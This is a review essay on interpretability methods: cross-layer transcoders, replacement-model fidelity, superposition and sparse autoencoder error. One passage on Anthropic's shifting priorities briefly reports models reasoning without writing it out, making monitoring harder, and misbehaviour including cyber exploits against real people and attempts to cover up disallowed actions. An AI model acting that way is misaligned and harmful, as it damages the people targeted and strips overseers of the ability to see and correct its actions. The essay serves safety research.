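Others have reached similar conclusions about neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, present neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat each neuron as a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream in certain contexts. In a companion post, they and their colleagues found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. Their claim, more modest than Cammarata's,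 is that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed and are useful for safety research.

The native units view can be compatible with part of the superposition hypothesis. Even if every neuron had a single clear function, the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream would still overlap and interfere, because neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions. The features sharing the stream would then be the functions of the model's own neurons, which researchers can already inspect. The view does rule out a much larger hidden network whose units are spread across many neurons.

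Much therefore depends on whether groups of neurons do anything that can't be understood one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap, citing the companion post, report that models implement facts in a "distributed and interpretable manner". A supporter of native units would stress that each contribution to a fact is interpretable, while a supporter of partial recovery would ask why a fact spread over many neurons should not count as one feature of a larger network.

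### Instrument

Ameisen and colleagues write that a method's power ultimately depends on how well it produces valid hypotheses about a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues likewise compare their tools to a microscope, which is valuable for the discoveries it makes possible. They describe attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses about Haiku, and present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, but do not assume that these mechanisms operate everywhere.

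Someone who treats a replacement model as an instrument can be flexible about which units it uses. Ameisen and colleagues note that per-layer transcoders, or even the model's own MLP neurons, can take the CLT's place in the rest of their procedure and still give useful insights. This flexibility would be odd if the aim were to recover one particular hidden network. In an instrument, CLTs only have to be useful enough to justify the extra compute.

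The instrument view also makes the best sense of the Dallas result. Haiku's answer of "Sacramento" is a finding about Haiku whether or not anything in Haiku corresponds to a single CLT feature. But hypotheses and spot checks are better at showing that a mechanism is present than that it is absent. If an attribution graph for a suspicious answer shows no sign of deception, a researcher has to know how much of the computation the graph leaves out, and whether the replacement model would have represented deception at all, before concluding that there was none. So when researchers want to rule out a mechanism, it matters again how closely the replacement model resembles the underlying model.

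### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful safety work. Two leading teams have moved from the first towards the second. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems.

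Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing models at different levels of abstraction.

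One reason Lindsey gives is a concern that models are becoming harder to monitor from their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites misbehaviour the team has had to investigate, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

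These reasons concern priorities rather than the superposition hypothesis, and they would be just as good if the larger sparse network existed and CLTs were slowly recovering it. The interest in other levels of abstraction is more relevant to the dispute, because Ameisen and colleagues had already found that CLT features are often more specific than the concepts they wanted to study. But a description can be correct even if it is too fine-grained to be convenient. The announcement is therefore at most weak evidence against partial recovery, though it does suggest that the team expects other work to produce useful results sooner than a full decomposition would.

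### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about five kinds of evidence. The expectations under the instrument view are mostly requirements, because that view involves no claim about what is inside the model.

| Evidence | Partial recovery | Imitation | Native units | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate as width grows | Rises, then levels off near a full match | Rises, with no natural stopping point | Rises, but the original neurons already match fully | High enough to suggest good hypotheses |
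| Content of the error | Features not yet learned | Whatever a sparse network fits badly | Neurons that the transcoder omits or blurs | Small on the prompts under study |
| Response to perturbation | Agrees, and more closely as width grows | Agrees nearby, with no reason to improve with width | Predictable from the neurons themselves | Main predictions hold in the underlying model |
| Agreement between training runs | High, and rises with width | Limited where several solutions fit equally well | High only where features follow neurons | Same conclusions after testing |
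| Comparison with neurons | Features clearly better | Features may look better | Neurons about as good or better | Use whichever works |

Partial recovery and imitation both predict that wider transcoders will match the model more often, so the rise that Ameisen and colleagues observed does not favour either view. They differ about where the rise should end. If the larger network has a definite number of neurons, a transcoder that has learned them all should match the model almost completely, and any further units should stay dead or duplicate existing ones. Under imitation, extra units can keep dividing the data into finer cases. Diminishing returns do not distinguish the two views either, because if the larger network has many rare features, wider transcoders would also recover them more and more slowly.

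On both views, the error should shrink as the transcoder gets wider, but for different reasons. If the error consists of missing features, a larger transcoder should turn much of it into new units that have clear meanings and recur across many texts. If the underlying model does something that has no sparse description, part of the error should remain or break up into narrow special cases. On the native-units view, the error should be simpler to describe in terms of neurons. For example, it might come mostly from a few neurons whose contributions the transcoder had merged.

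Perturbations are more informative, because a network can imitate the model's outputs without reacting to changes as the model does. A single disagreement is weak evidence against partial recovery, since an incomplete copy of the right network would also make errors once an effect reached the parts it lacked. The trend with dictionary size is better evidence, because larger dictionaries should give a more complete copy, which should predict the effects of perturbations better. Ameisen and colleagues found that the local replacement model and the underlying model responded fairly similarly one layer after a change and then drifted apart. They also found signs that larger dictionaries did slightly worse, which is some evidence against partial recovery.

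Agreement between training runs depends on how much of the larger network each run recovers. Suppose the network has 100 million neurons and two transcoders each recover a random 30 million. Only about 30% of the features in one would appear in the other, even though all the features in both were genuine. If both instead recovered the 30 million most active neurons, their features would match almost completely. Low agreement therefore does not refute partial recovery, but agreement should rise as transcoders get wider. Imitation could also produce high agreement, because two runs with the same data and loss could reach the same artificial solution. The instrument view allows runs to differ in individual features as long as they lead to the same conclusions about the underlying model.

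If a replacement model partly recovers the larger network, its features should be better units than neurons, because that network is supposed to separate what neurons mix. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. The researchers set every neuron activation below a cut-off to zero, applying one cut-off at a time to all neurons. Cammarata objects to standardizing neurons this way and would rather trust each neuron's own range of activity. The comparison also rewards sparsity, which training encourages in transcoders but not in ordinary neurons.

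The imitation view is also compatible with features that look more readable than neurons. Text itself has readable patterns, and a network that has to describe each token with few active units may pick up those patterns whether or not the underlying model uses them. Šekrst and Geld point out that the loss for a sparse autoencoder does not reward readability, and the same is true of a transcoder's. A supporter of partial recovery could count this as evidence for that view, since the features turn out readable without being trained to be. Readable features are stronger evidence if they also predict how the underlying model responds to changes better than its neurons do.

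## How much of the model is replaced and how much behaviour survives

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, not counting the token vectors and the final readout. The replacement model keeps the attention layers, which contain the other third.

The most direct test of a CLT is to run the full replacement model without error nodes and check whether it makes the same predictions as the underlying model.

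### The 50% match rate

Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on their 18-layer research model, using varied prompts from a public dataset that resembled the model's training text. They kept only prompts on which the model's top prediction was correct and had a probability below 80%. The limit was meant to filter out "boring" tokens that are too easy to predict. With their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the underlying model's on 50% of these prompts.

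The 80% limit makes the test harder. Suppose the model gives "river" a probability of 45% and "lake" 40%. An error that raises the odds of "lake" relative to "river" by a factor of 1.2 would change the top prediction. If "river" has 95% and "lake" 2%, the odds would have to change by a factor of almost 50.

The other condition, leaving out the model's mistakes, probably makes the test easier. A model is often wrong where several tokens are about equally likely, so this condition removes many near ties. The match rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

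The comparison uses only prompts where the original model predicts the text correctly, so any model that also predicts correctly will match it. A separately trained language model with quite different internal workings could therefore match on many of these prompts simply by being good at predicting text.

Comparing only the top tokens is also crude, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also measure the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the underlying model's probability for each token and the replacement's, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the underlying model's probability. The result is zero if the predictions are identical. Two invented cases show how the measures can disagree:

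| Underlying model | Replacement model | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| river 45%, lake 40%, all others 15% | river 42%, lake 43%, all others 15% | No | 0.002 |
| river 78%, lake 2%, all others 20% | river 30%, lake 25%, all others 45% | Yes | 0.53 |

The first replacement fails the top-token test although its predictions are almost the same. The second passes although it has lost most of the model's confidence. (The calculation treats all other tokens as one.)

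### Small errors in many layers

For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, averaged over layers, and L0 (the average number of features active on a token) was 88. For the largest Haiku CLT, which has 30 million features, the error was 21.7% and L0 was 235. The Haiku CLT's error was nearly twice as large, even though it had three times as many features and an average of 2.7 times as many were active on each token. The Dallas case and the other studies of Haiku rely on this less accurate CLT.

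These percentages may make the errors look smaller than they are, because normalized errors of this kind usually compare squared lengths. If these percentages do, the typical error vector is about 34% as long as the variation the replacement model should reproduce in the 18-layer model, and about 47% as long in Haiku.

The CLT also has very few active features per layer, about five on average (88 across 17 layers). It has to reconstruct the first MLP output from about five features, but can use all 88 for the last.

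These errors were measured in layers that receive correct inputs, but in the full replacement model errors carry over from one layer to the next. Ameisen and colleagues call the match rate a "hard" test because a single error can badly damage the final prediction.

Small losses at each layer can add up quickly. Suppose the replacement at each layer preserves the right prediction on 96% of the prompts where it has survived the earlier layers. After 17 layers, the model would still give the right prediction on about half of the prompts (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50).

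| Preserved at each layer | Left after 17 layers | Left after 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 50% | 9% |
| 99% | 84% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

Real errors do not follow this rule exactly. Some cancel out, and the residual stream carries much information past each layer unchanged. Others grow, because a slightly wrong state can activate the wrong features in the next layer. Still, a 50% match rate is compatible with fairly accurate layers, and transcoders of the same quality would do much worse in a deeper model. Under the same assumptions, a 95% match rate over 17 layers would require 99.7% at each layer.

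Reconstruction error does not predict the match rate well, because an error affects the output only if it lies in a direction that later layers use. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that earlier researchers preferred transcoders to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on MLP outputs partly because transcoders gave a lower KL divergence at a similar reconstruction error. In their own tests, a replacement built from the model's own neurons had a much lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite a higher reconstruction error.

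### Scoring attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also use two softer measures, which give some credit to an incomplete explanation. Both are based on how much each node of an attribution graph influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that those entering any node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the matrix *A* contains the scaled edges, *A*² contains the total strength of all two-step paths, *A*³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence of any node on any other is therefore an entry of

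B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

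For example, suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which promotes the output. At each of the three steps, the earlier node supplies 80% of the next node's input, and an error node supplies the other 20%. The completeness score is 0.80, because every node gets 80% of its input from something other than an error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. With only one feature between the token and the output, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would rise to 0.64.

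Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for two graphs of one example prompt. The graph from a CLT with 10 million features has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features scores 0.78 and 0.37. Their averages over many prompts also favour CLTs.

The two graphs differ little in completeness, so most of the gap in the replacement score probably comes from path length. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. One PLT path ran through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. Keeping 80% of the influence at each step would leave 60% after 2.3 steps, while keeping 78% would leave 40% after 3.7 steps. These results are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

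A shorter path raises the score whether or not the underlying model takes the same shortcut. The comparison also favours the CLT because it has about five times as many weights for the same number of features.

The match rate and both graph scores improved as CLTs got wider. The largest gain in the graph scores came from switching from PLTs to CLTs. Adding features brought further large gains, but these gains shrank as the CLTs grew.

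The pruned graphs that people study explain less than the unpruned ones, because pruned nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. With the default pruning, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and with stronger pruning it had 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

Researchers calculate the replacement score from the local replacement model, where error nodes give every layer correct inputs, so despite its name, the score does not measure how well the full replacement model works. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore group it with reconstruction error.

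### Behaviour that depends on attention

Neither score measures how the frozen attention patterns were formed, so a graph can score well while leaving out the step that decided the answer, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a two-layer model with attention and no MLP layers can make this kind of prediction. A replacement model keeps the original attention layers, so it might match the underlying model on such a prompt even if the CLT contributes little.

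Multiple-choice questions are a more complicated case of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked in what year the Second World War ended, offering (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and traced the model's answer of "B". The graph led back to a feature active on tokens following "(b)". It showed that the letter came from the second option but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They suspect that attention uses the features to find the right option, but call this largely conjecture. In many cases where attention determines the outcome, they found their graphs "essentially useless".

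Labelling each attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) by what it does on one prompt would not solve this. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that Haiku uses the same selection mechanism on a much broader range of text than multiple-choice questions, and that what a head does across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

### Replacing attention as well

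Researchers have tried to replace both the part of an attention head that computes the attention pattern and the part that copies information. To compute the pattern, which sets how much the head attends to each position, the head takes the dot product of a query vector at the current token position with a key vector at each position it can attend to. It then uses a separate set of weights to copy information from the positions it attends to.

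To explain where a head looks, Kamath and colleagues divide each score among pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The decomposition follows from the algebra. If the query is a sum of feature vectors *uᵢ* with activations *aᵢ*, and the key is a sum of vectors *vⱼ* with activations *bⱼ*, then

q · k = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

with one term for every pair. A single term might show, for instance, that a feature for "Aunt" at the current position and one for "the previous word was Aunt" at the earlier position together raised the score.

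*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes training transcoders to supply such features for GPT-2. One pair of transcoders replaces the queries and keys, another replaces the copying step, and a third kind replaces the MLP layers. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active on a token, with more in later layers.

With 15 active features on the query side and 15 on the key side, each attention score has 225 feature pairs. In a GPT-2 with 12 layers of 12 heads, a 100-token prompt has about 727,000 scores, or about 164 million pairs, so even a sparse description of attention needs heavy pruning before anyone can read it.

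*Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes how query and key transcoders can be trained together to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the original queries and keys. The attention pattern is a sensible target because rotating all queries and keys in the same way changes the vectors but not the pattern.

Another approach replaces whole heads with a larger number of simpler ones. An update in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes an early attempt to train a wide attention layer to copy the outputs of an original one. Some of its heads were interpretable. The sparse attention units mentioned earlier, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), follow a similar idea. Each unit has its own attention pattern but moves only a single number:

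zₜ = Σ Aₜₛ (w · xₛ)

Here *xₛ* is the vector at position *s*, *w* is the direction the unit reads there, and *Aₜₛ* is how much position *t* attends to *s*. The unit writes a fixed vector at position *t*, scaled by *zₜ*. Only a few units are active at each position, and the terms of the sum show which positions each unit's information came from.

OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* records that the team, based at Fudan University, combined Lorsa units with transcoders in February 2026 and called the results Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate attribution graphs from one of these models, built for the open language model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs have nodes for both attention units and transcoder features.

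### Fidelity in a chess model

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report fidelity figures for sparse replacements of both attention and MLP layers. They studied a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero in which each of the board's 64 squares is a token. Each layer received 16,384 transcoder features and the same number of Lorsa units, with 30 of each active on a square.

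For every replaced part, the average length of the error was less than 30% of the average length of the true output, and the replacement explained more than 60% of the variance. The attention replacements explained less variance in the middle layers. The replacements left up to 40% of the variance in a part's output unexplained, compared with about 11.5% for the MLP outputs of the 18-layer language model.

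These figures are for each part on its own. Replacing attention also doubles the number of places where errors can enter. If each of the 30 parts preserved the right move on 96% of positions, the whole network would preserve it on only 29%. Leela Chess Zero solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search, so running the fully replaced network on the same puzzles would be a good test of how much ability survives.

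Lin and colleagues used the replacements to find mechanisms, then tested these in the original network. In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The model gave this move a probability of only 28.75%. Three Lorsa units seemed to carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking these units' attention from h7 to d3 lowered the probability to 23.35%. Reversing each unit's contribution, by subtracting it twice, lowered the probability to 0.7%.

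A graph with frozen attention leaves out this kind of step. The test shows that these units influence the chosen move, but blocking the route had only a modest effect, which suggests that the model also carries the information in other ways. The replacement also leaves part of the attention mechanism unexplained. Lorsa units compute their attention patterns from queries and keys that nobody has divided into features, so a unit can show that h7 received information from d3 but not why it attended to that square.

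### Vision and image generation

Results for image models also depend on how much of the network researchers replace. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for two versions of CLIP, a model that can classify images by comparing them with written labels. The CLTs typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. For one version, accuracy was highest in the first and last layers and lowest around layers 7 to 9.

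When the researchers replaced MLP outputs in the later layers, the model classified images about as well as before, and sometimes better. They could also replace the outputs in every layer without losing accuracy if they did so only at one special position, which collects a summary of the whole image. In the smaller of the two versions, the original MLP layers still processed the other 49 of the 50 positions. Replacing all layers at all positions reduced accuracy.

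Classification accuracy can also stay high when much of the computation is lost. The researchers could recover the original accuracy while keeping the contributions of only four of the 12 layers to the final representation. A replacement that is more accurate than the original must also give different answers on some images, which may be useful but makes it a less exact copy.

*DifFRACT* (2026) tested transcoders on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. The paper compares them with SAEs at three points in the network, separately for the image and text parts. In all six comparisons, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate. Each comparison covers a single MLP layer, so errors can't build up across layers.

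The reconstruction figures are hard to compare across these models, partly because the replacements differ so much in sparsity:

| Model | Parts replaced | Features active on a token | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | MLP layers | 88 in total | About 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | MLP layers | 235 in total | 21.7% |
| Leela Chess Zero | MLP and attention layers | 60 in each layer | Less than 40% for every part |
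| CLIP | MLP layers | Up to 128 in each layer (TopK versions) | Typically 5–11% |

The CLIP replacements look the most accurate, but over 12 layers they can use up to 1,536 features on a token, about 17 times as many as the CLT for the 18-layer language model. (The papers may also normalize their errors in slightly different ways.)

### Match rates and the size of the larger network

If CLTs are partly recovering the larger sparse network, the match rate should approach 100% as they get wider. The current rate of 50% is only weak evidence that they aren't, because small errors at every layer would be enough to make it that low.

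A higher match rate would not necessarily mean that researchers had recovered more of the larger network. They could probably raise it by training the CLT to match the model's final predictions, so that later features learned to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. But the underlying model doesn't make those mistakes, so the corrections would have no counterpart in the larger network.

The reconstruction error also doesn't show what share of the network's features a CLT has found. Suppose the larger network has 100 million features, and the second most common is active half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The 10 million most common features would then account for 88% of all activations. If every activation mattered equally to the MLP outputs, a CLT with exactly those features would miss 90% of the network's features but have an error of about 12%, close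 to the actual figure for the 18-layer model.

Under the same assumptions, the most common million features would account for 76% of activations. The next 9 million would add 12 percentage points, and the last 90 million would add another 12. So diminishing returns from wider CLTs are not evidence that they have found most of the network's features.

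## What the reconstruction error contains

The estimate above assumed that all of a cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) error comes from features it has not learned. Error can also come from at least three other sources, and the views about replacement models differ most on which of these matter.

Missing features are the source that partial recovery emphasizes, and a larger dictionary should find them.

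Interference in the underlying model may also contribute to the reconstruction error. An ideal larger network would have no interference, so it would not reproduce the mistakes that interference causes in the real model. The resulting mismatch would remain however many features researchers recovered, and it would not be evidence against the superposition hypothesis.

The model may also contain structure that doesn't fit a list of sparse features, such as activity spread thinly over many dimensions or a quantity represented along a curve. A larger sparse network would then describe only part of the model.

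Finally, some of the error may come from training, which can leave a CLT with dead units or inaccurate activations even though better weights exist. Such errors are evidence about the training method, not the underlying model.

### Why a perfect larger network would still have errors

The toy model's pentagon shows how interference causes error. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the small network loses both and outputs a false value for feature 2. The larger network it simulates would get all three right, so a replacement that recovered the larger network exactly would mispredict the small network's output on such inputs.

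The size of this error depends on how often features collide. Suppose that each feature is active independently of the others, always at size 1. For the version of the pentagon that returns a lone feature at full strength, the table compares the true feature values with the small network's outputs:

| How often each feature is active | Variance in the outputs that the exact larger network leaves unexplained |
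|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 24% |
| 5% of inputs | 12% |
| 1% of inputs | 2.6% |

The same effect occurs in larger spaces. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) splits the error in reading a feature *i* into two parts:

reading − xᵢ = Σ xⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ) + aᵢ · z

Here *xᵢ* is the feature's true value, *aᵢ* is its direction, and the sum runs over the other active features. The vector *z* is any other noise in the state. If *k* features are active in *d* dimensions, the interference is typically about √(k/d), according to *The Ball and the Box* (2026).

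In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.10 with 20 active features and 0.22 with 100. Suppose the model has a million inactive features and treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. If the interference follows a normal distribution, 20 active features would cause about 0.2 false readings per token, while 100 would cause about 12,000, which could be enough to stop the model from working.

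A model may also be able to limit the errors caused by overlapping features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes an error-correction circuit for networks that compute with such features. One of the paper's constructions assumes fewer active features than the cube root of the number of dimensions, which would be about 12 for 2,048 dimensions.

### Predicting the error in advance

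If the hypothesis predicts some error, a supporter can attribute any observed error to interference. In the pentagon, an error of 11.5%, the figure for the 18-layer model's largest CLT, would fit if each feature were active on about 4.6% of inputs. An error of 24% would fit if the features were active more often. Since a supporter can choose the frequency afterwards to match either error, neither is evidence for the interference explanation.

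A real test would require supporters to estimate how many features are active and how much their directions overlap, without using the error itself, and then to predict the error's size from those estimates. Existing theory doesn't provide that prediction. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on the total interference among a given number of features, but it applies to reading feature values with a linear map. They point out that the bound doesn't imply any particular reconstruction error for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reads its features nonlinearly and is scored on how well it reconstructs the state.

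Supporters could also predict the direction of the error. A transcoder's weights show which of its features overlap, so researchers could calculate which false readings a combination of features should cause, then check whether the error points in the predicted direction on tokens where those features are active together.

A CLT could even be too accurate. If we expect interference to cause an error of 10% and the CLT's error is only 2%, the CLT has probably learned to reproduce the underlying model's mistakes. For example, it might have a unit that is active only when two particular features interfere with each other. Such a unit would lower the loss but have no counterpart in the larger sparse network.

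### How much of an autoencoder's error is predictable

Most detailed studies of reconstruction error concern SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined SAEs for three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 states from ordinary text, fitted linear maps on 150,000 of them, and tested the maps on the rest.

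The linear maps were fitted to predict the SAE's error from the original state. A feature that the SAE has not learned is still a direction in the state, so a linear map can predict much of its contribution to the error. Mistakes that the SAE introduces should be harder to predict this way, because its encoder is nonlinear.

Depending on the SAE, the maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, which Engels and colleagues summarize as about half of the error. Shi and colleagues caution that this score weights all coordinates equally, whatever their variance, so it is not exactly a share of the total error. A separate regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

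In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the linearly predictable part of the error was smaller in wider SAEs with the same number of active features, but the rest stayed roughly constant. In some other layers, the rest also fell a little as width increased.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve for the unexplained variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × width⁻⁰·³¹⁷

The curve gives a reconstruction error of about 31% for an SAE with 16,000 units and 22% for one with a million. If the curve held at larger widths, no number of units would bring the error below 18.6%. But this floor is an extrapolation from the widths tested, and a different training method might get below it.

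Wider SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. If the error came only from missing features, we would expect the error on a token to drop sharply once the SAE learned the missing feature, although it could drop slowly if the token had many missing features.

### Three parts of the error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model the error as the sum of features not yet learned, a dense part that no small set of directions can represent, and "introduced" error from the SAE's inaccuracies. They suggest that the linearly predictable error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense part, and that the rest is mostly introduced error.

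They tested this on artificial states whose features they knew. They took the output of one SAE as the state to be explained and passed it through the SAE again. They then hid some of the features to imitate a smaller dictionary and added random noise, either to the state (as dense structure) or to the SAE's new output (as introduced error). Their estimates of the two parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. The method failed when they built the states from random directions instead, so it depends on real features being arranged much like the SAE's own.

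Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, and the results suggest that the two parts differ. The SAE for the linearly predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other SAE, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are in the direction one would expect if the predictable part contains more missing features, but they are small.

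A poor encoder does not seem to explain the part of the reconstruction error that is not linearly predictable. The researchers kept each SAE's feature directions but chose the activations with gradient pursuit, a slower search. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but this part hardly changed.

These results give some support to the idea of partial recovery, since part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow. The error that doesn't shrink still has to be explained, and interference is a less obvious explanation for an SAE than for a transcoder. If a state is a sum of feature directions, an SAE with the right features and activations reproduces it exactly, however much the directions overlap. A transcoder has to predict the output that an MLP layer computed from noisy readings, so it can have the right activations and still get the output wrong. Interference from earlier layers may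 still be present in the states that SAEs reconstruct, where many small false signals could look like dense noise.

The regression does not transfer directly to transcoders either, because what a missing feature adds to an MLP output is a nonlinear function of the layer's input, which a linear map could fail to predict. Predicting the error from the true MLP output would be a closer equivalent, because a missing feature still adds to that output in a fixed direction. The 18.6% floor applies to one layer's residual stream and does not estimate how accurate a CLT could become.

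### Dense and curved structure

Sparse dictionaries are bad at representing activity that is spread evenly over many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a limit for dictionaries with perpendicular directions. If random activity is spread evenly over *n* dimensions and the dictionary can use only *K* units at a time, the dictionary captures at most about *K* log *n* / *n* of the activity. With 30 active units and 2,048 dimensions, that is about 11%, ignoring constant factors.

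Adding units barely reduces the error on dense, noise-like activity. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on states from GPT-2 small and on random noise with the same number of dimensions. According to the fitted curves, a dictionary ten times as wide would cut the error by about 45% on the real states but only 9% on the noise. If real states contain a noise-like part, that part would produce an error floor much like the one Engels and colleagues fitted. But the comparison doesn't show what the dense part is, or whether the model uses it.

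Curved structure causes a different problem. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle. Two numbers are enough to locate the point, but a dictionary that activates one unit at a time has to cover the circle with separate directions. With 8 evenly spaced units, each scaled as well as possible, 5% of the squared length remains unexplained on average. This falls to 1.3% with 16 units and 0.3% with 32, but the extra units only divide the same circle more finely.

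In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on points from a circle divided it among dozens of units before the loss levelled off. The paper warns that an SAE may reduce its loss more by dividing common curved features ever more finely than by finding rare features. Adding units to the dictionary could then reduce the reconstruction error without recovering much more of the larger sparse network.

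In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the geometry of a model's states affects reconstruction error, using 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured the states' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions they vary in locally, and the curvature of the surface they form. These measures were better than layer depth alone at predicting how quickly error falls as SAEs get wider. To separate the two effects, they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. Intrinsic dimension controlled how quickly error fell with width there, and curvature controlled how much error remained in the widest SAEs. In the Gemma models, they could estimate the error that remains however wide the SAE is at only six layers, where it followed the expected order.

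Curved representations can be consistent with a larger sparse network. Shi and colleagues describe circular representations of days and months in language models, but also a rival explanation in which a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features and their directions form a similar circle. Under the rival explanation, the larger network could have a separate neuron for each month. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to find out whether later layers use the position on the circle or the separate months.

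### Error when the hypothesis is true by construction

Artificial data can show how much error training alone produces. In an experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues generated states from 3,200 known sparse features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with one unit for each feature. Although the superposition hypothesis was true of these data, two common SAE designs explained only about 67% of the variance, and only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the learned ones. The task was possible, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common.

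Large errors are therefore compatible with the hypothesis. But explained variance can also be misleading, because an SAE that explains two-thirds of the variance may have found almost none of the true features.

Training can also omit a feature for reasons other than rarity. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the best dictionary of a given size can leave a feature in the error if that feature varies enough while the learned features are inactive. But if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, a dictionary with a "dog" feature and no "labrador" feature will mix some of the labrador direction into "dog". The missing feature distorts a learned one instead of appearing only as error, so the features in an attribution graph can be wrong in ways that its error nodes don't reveal.

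### The effect of errors on predictions

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it matters, so an SAE or a CLT with a small error could still miss something important. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on how a language model represents concepts. One part of the representation accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance but most of the effect on the output. When the researchers replaced this part with another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the rest instead, it did so in 5%.

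According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a model's states with SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Zaher and colleagues put the difference at several-fold, varying by layer. Gurnee's result seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually harmful.

The result depends on which random changes SAE errors are compared with. A change in a completely random direction mostly affects directions in which the model's states rarely vary, so it may have little effect on later layers. Two follow-up studies instead moved each state in the direction of the difference between two real states, and SAE errors were not especially harmful compared with these changes. SAE errors therefore seem to lie in directions that the model uses. Missing features would produce such errors, but so would a distorted copy of a feature the SAE had already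 learned.
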